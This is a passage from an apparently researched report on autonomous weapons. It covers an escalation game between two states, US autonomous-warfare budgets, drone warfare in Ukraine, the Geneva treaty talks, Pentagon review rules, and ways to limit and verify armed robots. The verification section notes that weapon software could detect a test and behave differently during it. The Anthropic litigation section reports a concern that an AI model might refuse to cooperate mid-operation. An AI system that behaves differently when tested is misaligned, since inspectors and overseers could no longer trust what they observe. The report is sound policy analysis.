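The game changes if East and West expect to meet again. Suppose each keeps approval as long as the other does, but drops it permanently once the other has. With *a* at 0.10, East gains 0.16 in the first clash by dropping approval and then loses 0.10 in every later one. East does better by keeping approval if it expects more than 1.6 further clashes on average.

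Mutual restraint requires that neither side know which clash will be the last, because nothing discourages cheating in that one. Patrols that meet on a border every week have a reason to hold back, but a government that expects to win or lose a war within days has much less reason to do so. An army might therefore require human approval for attacks through years of peace and drop the requirement on the first day of fighting.

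Each side must also be able to tell what the other has done. If West took five clashes to notice that East had dropped approval, East would gain 0.80 before West responded, and restraint would be better for East only if it expected more than eight clashes after that. A false alarm is also dangerous, because if West wrongly concluded that East had dropped approval, West would drop its own, and East would then respond to that real change.

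Whether East keeps approval also depends on who suffers from the accidents. Suppose the extra mistakes made by East's robots do harm worth 0.30 in total. If all of it fell on East, East would keep approval. If 0.20 fell on Western villages, East might count only the other 0.10 and drop approval. If West's robots did the same kind of harm to East, each side would end up with 0.20 instead of 0.50. Making governments pay for the damage their robots do abroad would give them more reason to keep approval, though a government at war is unlikely to pay its enemy.

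Scharre recommends that states reveal more about how they test military AI and invest visibly in safety, since a rival is more likely to believe a promise that costs money. He also advises officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race", because this encourages others to hurry. He points out that armies have their own reasons to keep control. The game includes commanders' dislike of weapons that behave unexpectedly only as part of *a*.

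### American money and the planned command

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For 2027 the Trump administration requested roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much, according to CSIS. Congress has not approved the request, and much of the money was for other things, so the increase does not alone show that there is an arms race.

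ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a $53.6 billion request, apparently the same money, though the article assigns it to a programme called Drone Dominance. The Pentagon wanted $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and staff. Only about 8 percent of the request was specifically for autonomy, and more than a quarter was for defences against drones.

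| Stage | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|
| First budget, late 2025 | $225 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | Roughly $54 billion |
| House committee's bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's draft, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion |
| Final 2027 budget | Not agreed by 5 December 2026 |

Nearly all of the $54 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wanted $350 billion for defence this way, on top of a regular budget of about $1.1 trillion. The House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and put $1 billion for DAWG in its regular bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate draft spreads its $3 billion across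 the military services, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

The larger sum now looks very unlikely. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* reports that on 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the reconciliation bill was probably no longer a way to get the money, although he still hoped to find it by other means. Congress had not yet agreed on overall spending totals and faced an 11 December deadline to keep the government funded.

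Even $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's first budget but less than 0.1 percent of the defence bill. Wallace's test concerns total military spending, which would almost certainly have grown by more than 10 percent if Congress had approved the full request. But drones accounted for only about 15 percent of the $350 billion; the rest included missile defence, AI data centres and factories. A single year of rapid growth in one country also doesn't show that a rival caused it.

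The spending test could also miss a real buildup. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if Congress refused the money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones and autonomous systems. The army could then have many more robots without spending more in total.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants a four-star general to run a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. The command would buy uncrewed weapons and get them to the troops faster. Hegseth named the preparatory work Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army, though Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France went on to win the war.

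The memo that Vincent obtained sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. Congress must authorise a full command of this kind. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put a robot-warfare command in its version of the annual defence policy bill in June. But by early December, support for including one in the final bill looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The memo says that without new legislation Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has.

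### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine's "Army of Robots" is a private venture that Mykhailo Fedorov launched at a technology conference in Lviv in September 2026. Fedorov announced the government's robot purchases when he was defence minister, and has since left the government. Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026) describes a plan to invest in defence companies, start new projects and test the results with the military. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, is the first lead investor in Fedorov's new investment firm.

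Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to strike a Russian soldier within six months, and within a year he wants robots and drones working under shared algorithms to take a Russian position without infantry, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Ukraine says it has already taken positions without infantry, so the shared algorithms would be the new part. They could do anything from planning routes to choosing targets, but only choosing targets would take the decision to attack away from humans.

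Russia and Ukraine are clearly reacting to each other in this war. Fedorov says that Russia copies and scales up new technology so quickly that Ukraine must always have the next generation ready. Ukraine also learns from Russia through TrophyLab, which its defence ministry launched in June to let approved companies and researchers study captured Russian weapons. Because the two countries are already at war, their competition can show how fast weapons change but not whether an arms race would have started a war between them.

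Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, told Reuters that the West had largely slept through the drone revolution and should prepare for ground robots to replace infantry. The Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post published as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, adds that factories do not yet make enough ground robots for armies to send them in swarms.

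Russia has the V2U and is building Svod, its answer to Ukraine's Delta software. Its Lancet munitions also carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last part of the flight, according to Kempkey and colleagues. CSIS calls for faster American experiments, arguing that Russia learns from every engagement while American officials deliberate. Yet Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote that argument, said in late November 2026 that autonomous drone technology still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Both can be true, but a rival still struggling with autonomy leaves the United States more time to test its own systems.

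China's part in the war is better documented than its own armed robots. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that it supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. They describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, develop weapons together and help each other avoid sanctions. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. This network could give China combat experience with uncrewed weapons without sending its own soldiers to fight.

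In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. Such a display is little evidence of how many the army owns or how autonomous they are. Some Chinese military writers have predicted a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre cites them alongside American writers who use the word "hyperwar" for much the same idea.

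This is not enough to apply Wallace's test to the United States and China, because China does not publish a budget for autonomous weapons comparable to DAWG's. American officials talk as if they were racing China, but the war in Ukraine would have made them want cheap drones anyway. Russia and Ukraine are clearly reacting to each other, but the public evidence on the United States and China fits "security dilemma" better than "arms race".

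### Smaller states and armed groups

The low prices that let a large army buy thousands of robots also help buyers with much less money. The Pentagon plans to buy about 340,000 small attack drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia carried a cheap commercial computer. A group that can buy such parts doesn't need a national arms industry to build a simple weapon that finds its own targets.

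Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. According to later reports, people linked to cartels also joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. That training cannot explain the earlier growth in attacks, and the researchers stress that so far human skill has spread, not AI. States pass on weapons more directly. Iran has supplied drones to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon, after learning from Russia's use of Iranian designs in Ukraine.

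Armed groups that care little about shooting the wrong people may find autonomy attractive. In the two-state game, a side with that attitude has a very low *a* and readily drops approval. A group that wants to terrorise a town may not need its software to distinguish soldiers from civilians at all. But a pilot with a video link can already do a great deal of harm with an ordinary drone, so such groups may have little reason to use autonomy until jamming disrupts their drones.

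Running many machines together is much harder than building one. A small group could hardly match the ten years of work behind Ukraine's Delta software, though a state might supply it with something similar. Falling prices may benefit large producers even more, since a small state able to afford a hundred robots may face a larger neighbour able to afford a hundred thousand. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 RAND assessment that cheaper and better uncrewed weapons could favour industrial powers able to make them in huge numbers.

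Wider access also adds to the risk of misreading an attack. If a homemade robot shot at a border post, the country attacked might blame its neighbour. Kempkey and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons in a proxy war, in which great powers back opposite sides, could mistakenly hit a great power's forces. They note that none of the dozens of Cold War proxy wars led to a direct war between the superpowers, but governments then usually had hours to decide how to respond.

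### Has competition shortened testing or review?

Scharre illustrates the dangers of rushing with the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, and in April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. No foreign rival was close to fielding a similar aircraft, so armies may cut testing even without an arms race.

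Fewer tests leave an army with a much less precise estimate of the danger. If a robot's software made no errors on 3,000 harmless objects, the army could conclude that the error rate was below 0.1 percent. If the army tested only 1,000 objects, proportionally about the same cut as in the V-22 programme, an error-free result would show only that the rate was below 0.3 percent. The army might then underestimate *a* and drop human approval when keeping it would be in the army's own interest.

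American leaders have openly put speed first. Lawfare quotes Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not do what people intend. Hegseth has also told officials to look for regulations that slow the adoption of new technology and that the Pentagon could change without Congress. In May 2025 he ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff by about half, citing duplication and cost. The cut makes thorough outside review harder for every kind of weapon, but it doesn't prove that competition with China or Russia shortened the testing of a particular robot.

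Other evidence suggests the opposite or is hard to interpret. The US Army is giving robot developers more access to its test ranges, which could mean more testing. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 50 new models of ground robot in roughly the first half of 2026, compared with 60 in all of 2025, according to Haber.ba's *Ukrajina pokreće “Vojsku robota”*. The ministry may have shortened its checks, or more companies may have applied. Ukraine also has a good reason to accept less testing, because soldiers may die while a useful robot waits for approval.

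Some weaknesses in the safeguards predate the current rush. Scharre cites a 2019 RAND assessment that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Armies are also used to accidents, which caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. A military that accepts such losses in training may also tolerate unreliable robots, especially if their mistakes kill people in another country.

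No public record appears to show that an army skipped particular tests on an armed robot because a rival was ahead. Secrecy could hide such a decision, and the people involved might not describe it that way. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to write safety, ethical and legal protections into the 2027 defence policy bill, so that Hegseth's officials could not remove them on their own to save time.

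## What limits have been agreed or proposed, and could they be checked?

Any protections Congress wrote into law would bind only American forces. In the game between East and West, a state that alone keeps human approval loses most of its duels against a rival that has dropped it. Many governments therefore want rules that bind everyone. They have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on them.

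### The Geneva conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on its legal status. The treaty's review conference, which ended early on 21 November, gave the group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The experts will develop the instrument further and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

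Armies that use autonomous weapons must already obey the laws of war. For example, they have to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Governments disagree about whether these laws are enough.

The Afghan news agency Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Seven of them, led by Brazil, had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. Campaigners want to hurry mainly because they expect these weapons to be harder to restrict once armies depend on them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The US Army's plans support that worry. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*,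 so some could reach troops before the experts in Geneva make their recommendation.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. In earlier rounds all three argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and Israel added that precise autonomous weapons could spare civilians. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on military AI, accuses America's rivals of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If so, a treaty that only the United States obeyed would put its troops at a disadvantage. But the accusation is also a good reason to want rules for those rivals, provided somebody can check whether they comply.

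Russia dragged out UN talks on autonomous weapons to prevent stricter limits, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one. A ban on guns that choose their own human targets would change little for Ukraine at present, because its operators still decide when ground robots fire.

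Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. It is, but the countries that blocked one in 2026 will have the same veto in 2028.

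The UN General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, which avoids the veto. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for talks on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Governments have bypassed consensus before, with the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined either treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could lose the members most exposed to a Russian attack for the same reason.

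### What the Red Cross proposal would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where, for how long and against what they may operate. The ICRC's main reason is that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. That makes it hard to judge beforehand whether an attack would harm too many civilians.

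Under this proposal, an army could keep a remotely operated gun such as the Droid TW and, within limits, a turret that shoots down drones by itself. It could not use a robot that picks out and shoots soldiers by itself. Banning such robots would probably prevent many of the worst mistakes, because judging people is the hardest task for software.

A ban on targeting people would do less to prevent escalation. In the border example, it would have allowed the first shots, which one robot fired at another. The munition that killed two soldiers was following radio signals to a control post, so its makers could argue that it targeted equipment. Restrictions on area and on automatic return fire would matter more in that example.

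### Would the public still object to accurate machines?

Campaigners often point out that most people oppose killer robots. Survey experiments suggest that this opposition comes partly from concern about errors. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024), a survey of a large sample of Americans, found that their attitudes depended significantly on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. It found only limited evidence that concern about human dignity increased opposition. In an earlier experiment, Horowitz (2016) found that Americans became more willing to use such weapons when this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries were doing so.

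Support for a ban could therefore shrink as the software improves, or even if manufacturers only claim that it has, since no public data would show whether they were right. Surveys about hypothetical weapons are a weak guide to how people would react to a real accident, though, and these sampled Americans. The case for limits on escalation depends less on accuracy, because two robots that identify each other perfectly can still keep returning fire.

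### The American review

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* supplies the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials review it again before troops receive it. Among other things, they must be satisfied that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator what to do if it can't.

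The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles and drones, which covers the Phalanx. A third exemption is for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects. On a plain reading, it could cover a gun robot that shoots at another robot to protect itself while an operator watches. If so, such a robot could start a clash like the one in the border example without having gone through the review.

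The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticised this waiver after the 2023 update, and noted that the Pentagon appeared never to have used the review. Outsiders have too little public information to tell whether the review would stop a dangerous weapon.

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. News coverage up to early December mentions no updated directive, so there is no public evidence of any change. The order calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct.

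In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a hurried rewrite of the directive from endangering Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop (2026). CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a chance to loosen them every year.

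### What the Senate would require

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence policy bill would turn the existing review into law. It would also require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene in or end an attack, to have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and to record the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place, according to the Arms Control Association.

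The reports of near misses might be the most useful part. If several units reported that the same software kept mistaking tractors for armoured vehicles, the Pentagon could fix the software before anyone died.

The bill would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It otherwise encourages autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not agreed on a final text by early December.

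Rules also need people to enforce them. The administration proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, though the Senate bill would give that office more work. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

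Suppliers have tried to set limits too. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts. A California court rejected one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under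 FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and there was no public sign of a decision by early December. If the ruling stands, a company that refuses to supply AI for autonomous weapons risks losing its other defence work.

### Limits on the machine itself

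Armies can build some limits into a weapon or its orders regardless of what governments agree in Geneva. Each limit reduces a particular danger but also gives the enemy something to exploit.

| Limit | Danger it reduces | Cost in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed area | A lost robot shoots across a border or into a village | The enemy can shoot from just outside the area |
| Fixed time | The robot is still active after the situation has changed or a truce has begun | Crews must keep renewing permission, even during an attack |
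| Only vehicles, drones or radars as targets | The robot shoots farmers or soldiers who are surrendering | Enemy infantry can walk up to the gun |
| Cap on attacks | A faulty machine repeats its mistake | The enemy can use up the cap with decoys |
| Halt when the link or network fails | Nobody can stop the weapon | Jamming switches the gun off |
| Staged software updates | One bad update reaches every gun | Most guns have to wait for improvements |

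Time limits need few staff but reduce risk less than they seem to. If crews renewed permission for 200 guns every hour and each renewal took 30 seconds, the work would take 40 hours a day, or five people on eight-hour shifts. But if a gun's permission were renewed 24 times in a row, the chance of a stray civilian vehicle arriving while the gun was active would be 38 percent, the same as for one activation lasting all day. The hourly check would reveal only vehicles that were already there. To reduce the risk much further, the army would have to leave the gun off for most of the day.

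A cap on attacks works best across the whole network. In the earlier example, a faulty update caused 125 wrong identifications in three hours, less than one for each of the 200 guns, so a cap on each gun would hardly have helped. Suppose the guns fire at everything the software flags, but the whole network stops and waits for a person's decision after ten attacks within an hour. Before the fault, the guns would make about three attacks an hour and seldom reach the cap. With the faulty software, they would make about 44 an hour and reach it in roughly 14 minutes, after nine or ten mistaken attacks.

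The same cap would be dangerous in a real assault. If 50 enemy vehicles came at once, the guns would stop after the first ten and wait for somebody to lift the cap. An enemy who knew about the cap could send ten cheap decoys first. The army could let an officer raise the cap when scouts report an assault, as long as officers don't start raising it routinely.

The American directive already requires part of the automatic halt. When a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its link, it must not select targets that no operator has chosen, but it may still finish an attack that an operator has approved. An army that needed more protection against jamming could connect its most important guns by fibre-optic cable.

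A network could also have a pause like the five-second one that helped stop the stock market's flash crash. Robots might be free to return fire, while the software waited five minutes before sending drones or mortar fire after the attackers. In the border example, that would have given the Eastern officer eight minutes instead of three to call off the munition. The delay would matter little against a fixed control post, but a mortar crew that fires and drives away could be gone by then.

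Trying an update on a few guns first exposes large faults quickly, but small ones can take much longer to detect. Suppose ten guns test an update and together assess 1,000 harmless people and objects a day. With the old software, they would raise one false alarm a day, an error rate of 0.1 percent. If the update raised the rate to 5 percent, there would be about two false alarms an hour, and the crews would probably notice within hours. If it only doubled the rate to 0.2 percent, there would be two a day, and it would take more than a week to distinguish the change from chance. An army at war may not want to wait that long for software that recognises a new enemy drone.

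Pentagon rules for software in general, which took effect in September, require a human to review and approve changes that AI makes to safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer might well catch a fault that would take a week to show up across ten guns, but could also miss one that appears only in fog.

All these limits hamper an army least on a border where nobody is fighting. If jamming stops a gun from firing for an hour in Donetsk, people may die, while on a quiet border the gun would probably have had nothing to shoot at. An army could accept strict limits in peacetime, when an accident might start a war, and relax them if a war began. A rival would want to know whether the army had relaxed them before then.

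### Can anyone check?

Traditional arms control deals mostly with things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and warships. Counting gun robots would not reveal whether a person or software chooses their targets, because an update can make a remotely operated robot autonomous within hours. If a weapon can already attack by itself and only policy prevents it, the army can change the crew's orders without updating the weapon.

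Random inspections would work well if states could not change the robots' software. Suppose a state has 1,000 gun robots and has secretly made 50 of them autonomous. Inspectors who examined 59 robots at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. But with a few hours' notice, the state could reinstall the permitted software on all 50 before the inspection and remove it afterward.

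The inspectors would also need to read the code, which would show a rival how the weapon recognises targets and how to fool it. They could instead test the robot by putting a target in front of it and seeing whether it fires without an operator, but software can be written to detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose engines ran cleanly only when the software detected an emissions test, and regulators took years to find out.

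A physical switch would be easier to inspect. A treaty could require a gun's firing circuit to stay open until it receives a signal from an operator's controller, and inspectors could check this by tracing the wires. But they would also have to check what sends the signal, because the orchestration layer could send it as easily as a person could.

Wreckage sometimes provides the evidence, as the missing antenna did in Zaporizhzhia. States could agree to fit every armed drone and robot with a receiver for a stop command, and anyone who recovered a wreck could check for one. This would catch only the most obvious violations, since a robot with a working receiver can still choose its own targets. The check would also be possible only after an attack.

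### Records that nobody can rewrite

Logs could settle some disputes after an attack. The Senate bill would require American weapons to record how they selected a target, and the Defense Science Board's "black box" would serve the same purpose. A neighbouring country would have little reason to trust such records if the army that owned the robot could rewrite them.

Cryptography can solve that part of the problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing even one word of the file produces a different string. Each evening, an army could send its neighbour the hash of that day's logs and keep the logs secret. If the two sides disagreed a week later about what had happened that day, the army would hand over the logs. The neighbour would compute the hash again, and a match would show that nobody had changed the file since the hash was sent.

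The match would not show that the logs were true when written. A dishonest army could have its software write "operator approved" beside every attack. The last records, which matter most, could be destroyed with the robot, and a government might refuse to show a rival the rest, even if refusing made it look guilty.

Logs would therefore be most useful to a government that had caused an accident and wanted to prove it was one. After the border clash, East could have used them to show that its robot had classified a turning turret as an attack and that no officer had ordered it to fire. West might still have been furious about its two dead soldiers, but it would have had reason to believe that East had not planned to kill them.

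### An incidents agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how captains behaved but did not limit the number of ships. Captains had to keep their distance, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies also exchanged information about incidents and met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not prevent every clash. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, but neither side opened fire.

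Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Its advantage is that it would regulate behaviour the other side can see. East can tell whether a Western robot is pointing its gun at a border post without reading the robot's code.

Such an agreement might have stopped the border clash at several points. If both sides had used a common digital signal for "you have crossed the line", the Western robot could have recognised the warning and turned back. If they had agreed to keep turrets pointing away from each other near the border, the Western robot would not have swung its gun to scan the area. A direct telephone line between the two control posts would have let the operators resolve any remaining problems, if they acted quickly.

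These rules would put a side that followed them alone at a disadvantage. In the duel between two equal guns, suppose that A has to spend 2 seconds turning its turret while B is already aiming. A's chance of winning falls from 50 to about 30 percent. If both turrets point away, the fight is even again, and each side would see within seconds if the other turned its gun. In the two-state game, restraint was worth more to both sides the sooner each could notice cheating.

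A limit on distance from the border is even easier to check. If both states kept their armed robots at least 5 kilometres back, satellites and drones could confirm it. A robot travelling at 10 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to reach the border, which would give the two sides time to telephone each other. The states would have to guard the border with soldiers or cameras instead. Loitering munitions could still cross the gap in a few minutes.

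An incidents agreement would not stop a government that wanted to attack. It might help an attacker, who could send the agreed signal for "lost robot" to get close before opening fire. After one such trick, other forces would stop trusting the signal. The 1972 agreement also relied on captains to use their judgement when a situation did not quite fit the rules. With robots, programmers would have to anticipate those situations, or the machine would have to stop and ask a person.
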